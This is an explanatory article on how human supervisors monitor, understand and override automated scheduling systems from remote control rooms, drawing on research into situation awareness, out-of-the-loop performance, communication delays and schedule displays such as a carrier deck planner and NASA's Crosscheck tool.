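# Human oversight of automated scheduling from remote control rooms: awareness, override and intervention

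## What automated schedulers decide and what their supervisors do

Automated scheduling uses software, called the scheduler, to decide which machine or crew does which task, in what order and when. Container ports use it to send vehicles to cranes, railways to order trains through junctions, and air traffic authorities to time departures. A supervisor, or operator, watches the scheduler's decisions, often from a control room far from the vehicles, and can change or block them. Studies of this supervision draw on operations research, which treats the allocation of scarce resources as a mathematical problem, and on human factors, which examines how people work with machines.

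### How a scheduler works

A scheduler needs a list of tasks, a list of resources that can do them (vehicles, cranes, tracks, runway slots), a set of constraints, and an objective function, which is the formula it tries to minimize or maximize, such as total delay. From these it produces assignments and times. Scheduling is difficult because the assignments depend on one another. A vehicle serving one crane is not free for the next, and a late start in one place delays another elsewhere. For this reason, as Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, many scheduling problems are NP-hard even in simplified form, which means that no known method finds the best answer to every large case in a reasonable time.

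*DSevolve* (2026) describes a factory scheduling problem in which each job is a chain of operations. The scheduler picks a machine for every operation and an order of work for every machine. Each operation must go to a machine that can do it and cannot start before the previous operation in its job has ended, and no machine can take on more than its capacity. Within these constraints, the scheduler tries to minimize the makespan, the time at which the last job finishes, or C_max = max C_i, where C_i is the finishing time of job i. The same description applies to a port if vehicles replace machines.

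Schedules soon need changing. *DSevolve* allows for new orders, machine breakdowns and processing times that differ from the plan. It measures the deviation in processing time as the actual time divided by the planned time, minus one, so a ten-minute task that takes twelve minutes has a deviation of 0.2. Certain events trigger replanning, the production of a new schedule because conditions have changed. The list of these events is finite, which matters a good deal to the supervisor because the software does not replan for something that happens on the ground but never reaches it as an event.

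One example from aviation is SMART, a planning system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using in September 2026. According to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the system uses AI to analyse airline schedules, weather, airport capacity, the state of the airspace and operational constraints, then predicts traffic flows and finds conflicts before they occur. It makes recommendations about routes and departure times and updates them through the day.

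### Rules, optimisers and learned models

Schedulers differ in how they get from inputs to assignments. A rule-based scheduler applies a simple priority, called a dispatching rule, such as sending the nearest free vehicle or taking the job with the earliest due date. These rules need very little computation, and *EvoDR* (2026), another factory study, gives their speed as the reason they are the usual choice for real-time decisions. An optimising scheduler searches among whole plans for the one that scores best on the objective function. *EvoDR* treats exact optimisation as inadequate where orders arrive unpredictably and the response has to be immediate. That seems too strong as a general claim, since Liu and colleagues describe a scheduler built around an optimiser that has run continuously at the disk-drive maker Seagate since June 2022, after staged trials and with operators monitoring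 it.

A learned scheduler contains a model trained on earlier schedules, an optimiser's solutions or simulated experience. Most schedulers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, choose which dispatching rule to apply at a given moment rather than assigning tasks directly, as *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) notes. In *DSevolve* and *EvoDR*, a large language model helps develop the rules themselves, so the distinction between rule-based and learned schedulers is not sharp.

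Liu and colleagues classify systems by which component finally determines the content of the schedule, which is probably the more useful division for a supervisor. In a solver-led system, the learned model only provides suggestions or a starting point, and the optimiser can overwrite them. In a model-led system, the learned model's output fixes the consequential choices, and the remaining software only fills in or checks the result. In intermediate systems, the model fixes some choices and an optimiser makes the rest. The division affects what "optimal" means on a supervisor's screen. If a model has already fixed which machine does which job, and the optimiser cannot change that choice, any proof of optimality covers only the remaining decisions.

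Researchers disagree somewhat about how good the learned schedulers are. The coating study says earlier work consistently shows that deep reinforcement learning beats dispatching rules and other search methods, though it adds that most of the tests used simplified benchmarks. Liu and colleagues, whose literature search ran to August 2026, find no basis for a general ranking, because the studies gave the competing methods different amounts of computing time and compared them against different rivals. In one case, the reference schedule came from an optimiser that was stopped after 1,800 seconds, whether or not it had proved its answer the best. The evidence better supports their more cautious conclusion that particular systems balance schedule quality against computing time well in particular settings.

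Liu and colleagues document four cases of learned scheduling in routine or sustained operation, all in manufacturing: assembly planning at Lenovo (four plants and 43 production lines), photolithography in chip-making, naphtha cracking, and scheduling in a semiconductor plant. The review did not set out to count such systems, so it doesn't show how common they are. But none of the four directs vehicles, trains, ships or aircraft. Subbu Bhat of the port-terminal software company Tideworks told Container Management's *Assist, recommend, automate* (2026) that he had not yet seen language models make day-to-day decisions automatically at scale. The typical control-room supervisor is therefore unlikely to be overseeing a learned scheduler, though rules and optimisers can also be hard to follow.

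### Supervisory control and oversight

Automation changes the operator's job more than it removes it. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe the change as a shift from direct operation to supervision. Engineers call this work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the task. An intervention is any action by the supervisor that influences how the system runs, including changing the goals or requesting a new plan. An override is a narrower kind of intervention that replaces or blocks a decision the scheduler has made or is about to make.

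Oversight is a related idea with a different emphasis, and for a long time it had no agreed definition. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer one that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

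Because oversight must be "deliberate", an organisation has to assign the role and train someone for it, rather than rely on whoever happens to be in the room. Oversight must also be effective, so a supervisor who watches every screen and presses the right buttons without reducing the risk of harm has not met the test. A bad schedule usually causes lost time rather than a collision, and this can also count as harm because Gaube and colleagues allow for several goals at once, with safety first and operational efficiency second. Their framework also has slower layers, in which developers and compliance staff act on patterns over days or weeks, but the supervisor of a live schedule works in the real-time layer.

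The same paper separates three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This is all the supervisor has to do when a scheduler passes on an exception, an event it cannot resolve. Error detection requires the person to find a bad decision that the system has presented as normal and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to correct bad decisions and leave good ones alone, well enough that the person and the system do better together than either would alone. A supervisor who is excellent at handovers can still make the schedule worse on an ordinary day by overriding sound decisions.

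The framework is conceptual. Its developers tested whether a template based on it was usable in four domains, including air traffic control, but did not measure how well any overseer performed. The framework provides terms for stating the question, but answering it requires evidence from experiments and practice.

### Approval and veto

Some automated schedulers act only after a supervisor approves their recommendation, while others act unless a supervisor vetoes it. Both kinds may show the same assignment on the same screen, but they differ in what happens when the supervisor looks away. With the first kind, work stops or the old plan stays in force, while with the second, the scheduler's decision takes effect, whether good or bad.

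SMART belongs to the first kind. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported in November that the system now covers all 22 of the country's en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. FAA specialists in Washington analyse its output and send scheduling recommendations to a command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities. Local managers decide whether to carry them out, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A second FAA system, FMDS, will work similarly. It estimates traffic flows and capacity shortages, and, according to the FAA, managers at the command centre will use it to adjust flight schedules and trajectories themselves.

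This much human attention is possible partly because the pace is slow. The FAA counted 180 flights that SMART had helped to reroute between 21 September and 10 November, or fewer than four a day, with an average saving of ten minutes per flight. This count excludes any recommendations that the managers turned down. If an imaginary port scheduler issued 300 vehicle assignments an hour, a single supervisor who had to approve each one would have twelve seconds for it and no time for anything else. At that rate, it is almost unavoidable to give the supervisor a veto instead, or to send only the exceptions to a person.

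Liu and Xu propose a graded scheme in which AI acts alone on low-risk routine work, proposes decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only provides support when the risk is high. The scheme is sensible for decisions that stand alone, but it is harder to apply to a schedule, where almost every assignment looks like low-risk routine work and any damage comes from the combination of assignments.

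A veto also gives only limited control over a schedule. Liu and colleagues point out that a software component that can only permit or block a schedule's release provides a check on the schedule but does not determine its content. The same surely holds for people. When a supervisor blocks an assignment, someone or something must still work out which vehicle to send instead.

### A two-crane example

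Suppose two cranes, A and B, each need a vehicle, and two vehicles are free. Vehicle 1 is 1 minute from crane A and 2 minutes from crane B. Vehicle 2 is 2 minutes from A and 6 from B. The objective is to minimize total driving time.

A supervisor watching crane A sees the scheduler send vehicle 2, although vehicle 1 is nearer. Taken alone, the assignment looks like a mistake that wastes a minute. But if vehicle 1 goes to A, vehicle 2 has to make the long trip to B, and the total is 1 + 6 = 7 minutes. The scheduler's plan costs 2 + 2 = 4. The supervisor who "corrects" the assignment saves one minute at crane A and loses four at crane B, possibly on a different screen. (A rule-based scheduler that served crane A first with the nearest vehicle would have made the same error.)

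Now suppose a lane is closed on the route from vehicle 2 to crane A, and the closure is missing from the scheduler's data. That trip takes 9 minutes instead of 2, and the other trips are unaffected.

| Plan | To crane A | To crane B | Total, lane open | Total, lane closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's choice | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Override: nearest vehicle to A | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 6 = 7 |

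The same override that was a mistake in the previous case now saves four minutes. The scheduler's output may look the same, because it still computes a total of 4 and its plan still satisfies every constraint in its model. Liu and colleagues stress that the built-in safeguards of such systems cover only the constraints that someone has encoded. The scheduler will not replan until it registers an event, such as vehicle 2 failing to arrive, and by then several minutes have passed.

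A supervisor who knows that the lane is closed also needs to estimate how long the detour takes. Let t be the time in minutes that vehicle 2 now needs to reach crane A. The scheduler's plan totals t + 2 minutes and the override totals 7, so the override is better only if t is greater than 5. If a short detour makes the trip 4 minutes, the scheduler's plan totals 6 minutes and is still better. A supervisor who overrides the plan because of the closure, without estimating the detour, may therefore make the schedule worse.

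The objective function can also be wrong, even when the map is correct. Suppose the lane is open but the ship at crane A is about to miss its tide, so each minute there matters five times as much as a minute at B. The scheduler's plan then has a weighted total of 5 × 2 + 2 = 12, and the override has a lower total of 5 × 1 + 6 = 11. Here the supervisor knows about a priority that nobody put into the formula.

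The number of possible plans grows from two with two vehicles and two cranes to 3,628,800 with ten of each. A supervisor cannot check the scheduler's choice against that many alternatives, so they have to contribute by using information the software lacks, and they must get it in time to act on it.

Gaube and colleagues list several preconditions for oversight. The right information must be available, and the person must detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to act. A workable intervention must also exist at that moment. In the example control room, the supervisor must notice a closed lane that may be out of sight, understand that it affects vehicle 2 and by how much, and act before the two vehicles have gone too far for a swap to help. The new schedule as a whole must also be better than the one it replaces.

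## How a remote supervisor keeps track of the system's decisions

To catch a problem such as the closed lane in time, a supervisor has to know what is happening and how it will affect the schedule. Human factors researchers call this situation awareness. The usual definition comes from the engineer Mica Endsley in 1988. Endsley (2000), in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future.

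### Seeing, understanding and foreseeing a delay

Suppose a scheduler controls a railway junction. According to the timetable, a freight train leaves the junction at 10:00, enters a single-track section at 10:08 and clears it at 10:13, two minutes before a passenger train enters from the other end. Today the freight train leaves at 10:06. A supervisor who sees that it is six minutes late has reached the level of perception. Comprehension means also knowing that the scheduler held the train to let a late express go first. Projection means working out that the freight train will now reach the single track at 10:14 and clear it at 10:19, although the passenger train needs it at 10:15. Either the passenger train waits four minutes, or the freight train waits six while the passenger train comes through.

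The supervisor also has to predict what the scheduler will do. The scheduler may already have planned for the passenger train to wait, so nobody needs to intervene, or it may lack the information it needs to detect the conflict. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) says that a person must track the state of the automation as well as the task and the surroundings, and that people often understand the automation's state poorly. Pilots with this problem ask questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?"

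A person can be well informed about one part of a system but badly informed about the whole. Endsley calls knowledge of the part local awareness, which supports a single goal, and knowledge of the whole global awareness, which a person needs to choose between goals. The supervisor who sent the nearest vehicle to crane A had good local awareness but missed the problem that choice caused at crane B.

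### How researchers measure awareness

The standard method is to freeze a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, ask questions at each of the three levels, and compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. A railway version might ask which trains are late, why the freight train has stopped, and which trains will next need the same track. Endsley's version is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Kaber and Endsley (1997) used it in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* with 30 university students, who had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. Each ten-minute awareness trial contained three random freezes. The technique is still in use, and a 2026 experiment by the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory used it with 24 aviators.

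Researchers cannot pause a working port or railway to question its operators, so some ask their questions while the task continues. In an experiment on supervising drones, operators received questions by chat, such as how many hostile targets they had destroyed so far, and the experimenters recorded the speed and accuracy of the replies. This is closer to real work, but a well-informed operator may reply slowly because they are busy.

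Other researchers infer awareness from mistakes, such as following bad advice from the software. That measure is convenient but somewhat circular. If a missed failure counts as evidence of low awareness, low awareness can't also independently explain why the person missed it.

### How supervisors fall out of the loop

A supervisor is "out of the loop" when they have lost track of the system and are therefore slow to take over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to cause this in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can, which is mostly the simpler work. As Porathe (2021) summarises the argument in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, the automation then hands over full responsibility when things become too complicated for it. By then the operator has had little practice, and the job needs more skill than usual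 because something has probably gone wrong. A scheduling supervisor faces this problem when handling exceptions that the system cannot resolve.

Porathe gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot handed control to a relatively inexperienced pilot. The crew could not make sense of what the screens showed.

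Bainbridge's argument explains why it is hard for a supervisor to take over when the software prompts them to. A supervisor may also fail to notice that help is needed. Researchers usually trace this failure to a gradual process that starts with a loss of attention. Watching for a rare event is tiring, and vigilance, the ability to stay alert, declines with time. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, relate this decline to the mind's tendency to drift to matters unrelated to the task.

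In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a long shift from the effect of having little to do, which usually occur together. Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. The autopilot changed the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, and the volunteers judged whether each change obeyed a simple rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. Short waits were the most common, and the frequencies followed an exponential curve, so a volunteer who had already waited a long time had no particular reason to expect a change in the next second.

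The volunteers reacted more slowly when they had to respond less often. They also looked around the display less, both after long waits and late in the session, but other measures, including blinks and eyelid opening, differed between the two conditions. The study was small, and its longest wait was only a minute and a half. The analysis also excluded trials in which a volunteer gave no answer, about 10 per cent, so the reaction times may leave out the worst lapses.

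A dispatcher who orders trains by hand has to compare them and remembers the comparison, but a supervisor who passively watches a scheduler can see the same result without having compared anything. Kaber and Endsley describe the supervisor's work as observing a computer's actions and agreeing or disagreeing with them, a role for which they consider people badly suited. Because the scheduler made the decision, the supervisor may know that a freight train is standing at a signal but not know why.

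Supervisors can also rely too heavily on the scheduler, because the better it performs, the less reason they have to check it. Endsley describes an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation leaves the people overseeing it less likely to know what they need to know when they must take over. Her figures on driverless cars are old, but they show how quickly the waits between takeovers can grow. Google's test cars in California drove an average of 1,244 miles between disengagements (occasions when the automation stopped driving) in 2015, and 5,596 miles in 2017. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one disengagement every 41 hours in 2015 and every 187 hours in 2017. The longest wait in the 2026 experiment was very short by comparison.

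A supervisor can rely too much on a scheduler without trusting it blindly. A supervisor with calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do in the current circumstances, might leave the scheduler alone for most of the day and check it closely when its data are doubtful. But the supervisor has to know when the data are doubtful. A supervisor who has stopped looking can't answer Endsley's questions about whether the system is getting good data and whether it is working within the conditions for which its designers programmed it.

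Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific in the 1980s. The autopilot corrected for the imbalance, so the pilot didn't notice it until the autopilot reached its limit. The aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. A scheduler can similarly hide a crane that gets slower every hour by sending it spare vehicles. Departures stay on time until no spare vehicles are left, so the supervisor doesn't learn of the fault until the delay begins.

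After noticing a problem, a supervisor still needs time to understand it. Endsley's main example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, which had the identifier R on their map, so they entered R into the flight computer. In the computer's database, however, R was a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened before they turned back. The aircraft was descending throughout. The pilots knew their altitude, but there was no sign that they knew how close they were to the mountains.

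### What the experiments found

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this explanation in an experiment published in 1995. Participants did a navigation task at several levels of automation with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored knowledge. After the expert system failed, participants with lower awareness took longer to make decisions, and the amount of control participants had kept also made a difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites the experiment on the link between low awareness and out-of-the-loop performance.

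In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on different degrees of automation, including this one. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so the researchers compared rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and again by outcome, counting two outcomes as different only if the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to +1. For n conditions without ties, tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2), where C is the number of pairs of conditions in the same order in both rankings and D is the number in the opposite order. If awareness falls with every increase in automation across three conditions, all three pairs are in the opposite order and tau is −1.

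| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Mean tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person takes over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tends to help when the system works normally and to hurt after it fails. The evidence that automation reduces awareness is weaker than its reputation suggests. Awareness fell with automation in five of the 11 experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two, and the average effect was barely distinguishable from zero in a one-tailed test (p = 0.049). Endsley's own experiments gave different results. In the 1995 experiment, tau was −0.84 for both awareness and performance after the failure. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness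 and workload* (1999), tau was +0.60 for awareness, and performance after failures hardly changed with the degree of automation.

In the meta-analysis, losses were much larger when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, which is what a scheduler does. Across the six experiments that compared the two kinds of automation, the tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of the six appear to have supplied a result for that outcome (−0.82 and −1). It is plausible that people remember choices better if they have made them, but the −0.90 is weak evidence for this.

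It is also unclear how far these findings apply to control rooms. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning think the choice of studies for the meta-analysis was reasonable, but doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any fairly complex system. They think simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers should study complex workplaces and develop principles from there. This objection is serious because a port supervisor has colleagues, a radio and years of experience, all of which a student clearing coloured boxes lacks.

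In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, students handled the most boxes when they made the choices and the computer helped carry them out, and fewer when the computer also helped devise strategies. In results Endsley presented in 2000, people recovered most slowly from a failure if the automation had let them queue tasks in advance. A schedule is a queue of tasks, often a long one, so its supervisor may recover more slowly than someone who chooses each task as it comes up.

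Newer work partly supports this picture but does not settle it. In the 2026 autopilot experiment, people also reacted more slowly when they had less to do. The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a path-planning experiment by Marquez and Cummings in which participants performed better with an automatically proposed path but had lower awareness. Research on partly automated cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found unsuitable levels of mental workload while others found levels similar to manual driving.

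People may be more likely to miss a problem when it is less visible. In driving-simulator experiments, de Winter, Stanton and colleagues found that participants responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often failed to react when the automation failed at low speed. A bad assignment in a schedule is more like the automation failure, because the vehicle sets off for the wrong crane at its normal speed, with no visual warning.

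### What distance takes away and what it adds

Endsley lists a change in feedback among the causes of falling out of the loop, and moving the supervisor to another building changes the feedback again. Operators in remote ship operation centres, for example, take over the work of officers who used to stand on a bridge. In MUNIN, a research project on unmanned ships in which Porathe took part, the plan was for one operator ashore to monitor up to six ships in calm conditions, using sensor data on weather, engines and nearby traffic.

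An officer on board hears the engine sound change, feels the hull slam into a wave and notices a small boat without deliberately looking for it. A supervisor ashore gets these signals only if someone anticipated the need for them and provided a sensor, a link and a place on a screen for each. Porathe worries in particular about seamanship, such as knowing when a ship in a following sea is about to swing sideways. Operators may lose that feel after years at a desk, and the next generation may never have been to sea.

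Porathe illustrates the point with a story from a great-grandfather who captained a coastal steamer near Islandsberg, on the Swedish west coast, in the 1930s. In a westerly storm, waves there roll in over shoals and bounce back off a cliff. The great-grandfather said that a captain with enough nerve could find smooth water 40 to 50 metres from the cliff, where the waves cancelled each other out. On a map ashore, a ship taking that route would look as if it were heading for the rocks. A remote supervisor who didn't know about the smooth water might well override a sound decision, and software without that knowledge would never propose the route. The same lack of information caused the problem with the closed lane.

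Working ashore can also give an operator extra information, such as several ships on one map, position reports from other vessels and messages from traffic centres. But software has already filtered most of it. Endsley uses the term "false worlds" for a related problem in the cockpit. The flight computer displays the route the crew entered so clearly that a busy pilot may not check it against a paper map. A control-room screen can mislead in the same way if it relies on the scheduler's own data, because a lane that is open in the scheduler's model will look open to the supervisor even if it is blocked.

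Ports face similar difficulties. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) describes a port where separate programs adjust docking times, ship routes and equipment after bad weather has made several vessels arrive together. If the programs do not communicate their decisions well, the human supervisors may have to override them without fully understanding them. This is a position paper without experimental data, and Porathe's account rests on experience and argument, so neither shows how much awareness supervisors lose by working remotely.

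### When the link is slow or fails

A delayed link shows the supervisor out-of-date information. If a ship moves at 12 knots, about 6 metres per second, and its position takes 10 seconds to arrive, the symbol on the screen is about 60 metres behind the ship. If data and commands each take d seconds to travel and the supervisor takes h seconds to respond, the ship receives the command 2d + h seconds after the event that prompted it.

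Southern (2010), in *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, simulated how such delays affect an automated scheduler for drones. Planning software at a ground station proposed a list of tasks, the operator approved or changed it, and four drones divided the approved tasks among themselves. The operator saw the list but not the full plan. The drones searched an area for moving targets, revisited them often enough to keep track of them, and destroyed the hostile ones once the operator approved.

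Southern varied the network as well as the delay. In a fully connected network, 20 one-way links let the ground station and the drones send messages directly to one another. A second network divided the drones into two groups that could communicate with each other only through the ground station. The sparsest network had only five links, arranged in a ring, so a message might need up to four of them to reach its destination. Each link added a delay of between 0 and 10 seconds. With the longest delay, a message took 50 seconds of the ten-minute mission to travel around the ring.

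The operator in these simulations was a statistical model that Southern built from the response times and habits of 30 people in an earlier experiment. The model took an average of 5.2 seconds to review a new plan, for example, and changed the plan 32 per cent of the time. Simulating the operator made it possible to run 3,780 missions, 30 for each combination of network, delay and interval between prompts to replan.

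The drones searched less of the area and found fewer targets with a 4-second delay than with none, but extending the delay to 10 seconds caused no significant further loss. Tracking and destroying targets became steadily worse as delays grew, most steeply in the ring network. The network with two groups did about as well as the fully connected one despite having 40 per cent fewer links, which suggests that the number of relays a message needs matters more than the number of links. Tracking probably suffered because a drone had to return to a moving target within a time limit, and the operator had to approve each new visit. Southern found no evidence that more frequent replanning could make up for poor communication.

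The simulation provides much less evidence about awareness. Its simulated operator responded in the same way however bad the links became, whereas a person might grow cautious, lose track of the drones or start to ignore a screen that was always out of date. Southern acknowledges the first part of this problem and recommends experiments with people. The model's results did not differ significantly from those of the 30 participants, but that comparison covered only missions with perfect communication.

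A link can also fail completely. The MUNIN project assumed that a ship that lost contact with the shore would stop. Porathe thinks this could be the wrong choice and prefers that the ship do whatever is least risky at the time. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, it could continue for a while. In a busy lane in the English Channel, it could check for traffic, leave the lane, stop, and send out a recorded warning. The software on board makes the decision alone, and the operator ashore has lost the camera and radar images.

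Porathe's first proposal is for the control centre to run an exact copy of the ship's decision system, fed with the same information. As long as the link works, the copy should reach the same decisions as the ship. If the link fails, the copy would continue from the last shared information and show the operator what the ship is probably doing.

The copy can be accurate only while its information is accurate. Suppose the link fails just as the ship's radar picks up a fishing boat. The ship turns 30 degrees to avoid it, but the copy has no record of the boat and continues straight ahead. At 12 knots, the real ship and its symbol are about 190 metres apart after one minute and 960 metres apart after five. Porathe accepts that such a simulation soon goes out of date and recommends it only for short interruptions. An operator who is used to the copy may also mistake a simulated position for a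 real one, unless the screen clearly marks when the data stopped.

### Bringing an absent operator up to date

Even with a perfect link, an operator supervising six ships can usually attend to only one at a time. Porathe proposes a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop" display to address this. When the ship's software raises an alarm, a window opens with only the information needed for that problem. It shows the situation, how the software interprets it, the action the software plans to take, and the other actions available. A timer shows how long the operator has to decide. If the operator does nothing, the software carries out the planned action.

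The display is for decisions about the next one to ten minutes. Porathe leaves split-second decisions entirely to the software. The ship may also start its preferred action before the operator responds, subject to the operator's veto, so that a slow reply or a broken link does not leave it without a plan. On flight 447, by contrast, the automation handed control to people who did not yet understand the problem.

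Porathe presented both proposals as desk research. Because of the pandemic, the work did not include interviews or focus groups with users, let alone an experiment, so the paper does not show that either idea helps. Aids of the second kind can be tested, however. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment by Scott and colleagues on operators who were interrupted while supervising several drones. The experiment compared a short playback of recent events and a timeline with bookmarks against no aid. A similar test of Porathe's display could measure how long operators take to reach a correct decision and, by freezing the simulation, how much they know when they make it.

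Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that the software keep a log of what it does while the connection is lost and flag its least certain decisions when the connection returns. If it had rerouted a vessel without a current weather report, for example, it would prompt the operator to check that decision first. A scheduling log would also need to show which later assignments depended on the doubtful decision, since an operator who corrected only that decision might leave those assignments in conflict.

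Porathe points out that the main weakness of an alarm-driven display is its reliance on the software to detect a problem and diagnose it correctly. If the diagnosis is wrong, the operator loses time reading about the wrong thing, and if the software detects no problem, the window never opens. For example, a scheduler that has no record of a lane closure raises no alarm when it sends a vehicle toward that lane. The display could therefore help with a handover but would hardly help the operator detect the system's errors.

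## How displays and explanations make a schedule understandable

An operator has to read the schedule itself to catch problems that trigger no alarm. When the scheduler proposes a change, the operator needs to see the present and proposed schedules, how they differ, why the scheduler proposed the change, and what would happen without it. Drawing both schedules on one screen shows what changed. The reasons are harder to show, because a finished schedule contains only assignments and times.

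### The aircraft carrier deck planner

Naval officers have long planned movements on an aircraft carrier's deck by pushing metal aircraft shapes around a table, as MIT News reports. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built planning software to help them. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes the software's screens, which let the operator watch the deck, request a new schedule and review the result. The operator decides when to replan and must approve each new schedule before it takes effect.

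The main screen combines a map of the deck with two sets of timelines. In one set, each aircraft has a bar with its tasks for the next hour, such as taxiing to catapult 1, taking off, flying a mission and landing. In the other, the four catapults and the landing strip each have a bar showing when aircraft will use them. Only the catapult's bar shows which other launches need the same catapult as a given aircraft. A similar timeline for the vehicles that the cranes shared could have helped the supervisor in the two-crane example.

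The resource timeline also shows when one operation blocks another. The landing strip and the port-side catapults occupy the same part of the deck, so aircraft cannot land and launch there at the same time. While one operation is under way, the timeline greys out the resources the other would need. Without the grey areas, an operator might think an idle catapult was available.

If an aircraft develops a fault, its box turns red and moves to the top of the list. For a fault with a deadline, such as a fuel leak, a vertical red line on the resource timeline marks the "point of no return". In the published example, the operator has slightly more than ten minutes to replan. Ryan and colleagues describe this line as both the moment the fuel runs out and the moment after which the scheduler can no longer find a workable plan. The second moment must come slightly earlier, because the aircraft needs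 time to land before its fuel runs out.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) define the limit more precisely in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, which covers railways, power grids and air traffic. Their "last time to decide" is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If the freight train in the junction example must stop before it reaches the single track at 10:14, and stopping it takes three minutes, the last time to decide is 10:11, so a line drawn at 10:14 would mislead the supervisor.

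To request a new schedule, the deck operator first ranks four groups (airborne aircraft, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles) by dragging them onto five levels of importance. The ranking sets the weights in the objective function, so the operator can change the formula without seeing it. The operator can also mark particular aircraft as priorities and drag their tasks earlier or later. The planner follows these requests as closely as it can without breaking hard limits such as fuel. In an example from MIT News, a deck handler who knows that a pilot has a history of shaky landings moves that pilot's landing earlier to leave time for a second attempt.

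On the review screen, each aircraft's bar shows the current schedule in its upper half and the proposed one in its lower half. A second copy of the resource timeline appears below the first. A diamond divided into four triangles summarises how the proposed schedule affects the four groups. A small green triangle means the schedule is better for that group, and a large red one means it is worse. An operator can therefore see when a plan helps the aircraft but hurts the crew, which a single total would not show.

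This design shows the current schedule, the proposal and the differences between them well, but it gives little indication of the reasons for the proposal. In one simulation, the planner treated a catapult as permanently out of service because a crew member was briefly standing too close to it. An operator reviewing that plan might notice that the catapult's bar was empty but would have to guess why. The comparison also has limited value if a failure has made the current schedule impossible, because a proposal can improve on that schedule and still be poor.

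Ryan and colleagues had interviewed naval personnel and demonstrated the system to them, but had too little access to them for a comprehensive usability study. They were also still working on a way to highlight requests that the planner had failed to meet. The design is a persuasive argument about what operators need, but when the group published it, it was still unknown whether officers detect more bad plans with split timelines than with a list of times.

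### Why a task was left out

A missing task is harder for an operator to investigate than a misplaced one, because the schedule shows nothing to inspect. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that addresses this problem for NASA's Perseverance rover. It explains why the rover's scheduler could not fit a task in and which constraints would have to change.

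The scheduler places tasks in order of priority and never moves one it has already placed. This saves computing time, which matters because the rover's processor runs the scheduler several thousand times more slowly than a typical laptop. But a task placed early can block a later one, so an explanation of why a task is missing from the schedule has to cover the order in which tasks were placed as well as the missing task's own constraints.

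Crosscheck starts by finding the earliest point at which the missing task would have failed. It reruns the scheduler with only the missing task and the higher-priority half of the other tasks. If the missing task fits, some task in the lower-priority half caused the problem. Otherwise, the cause is in the higher-priority half. Crosscheck keeps halving the range, so a plan with 64 tasks needs about six reruns. Tasks after the failure point cannot have caused it, so planners need not change them.

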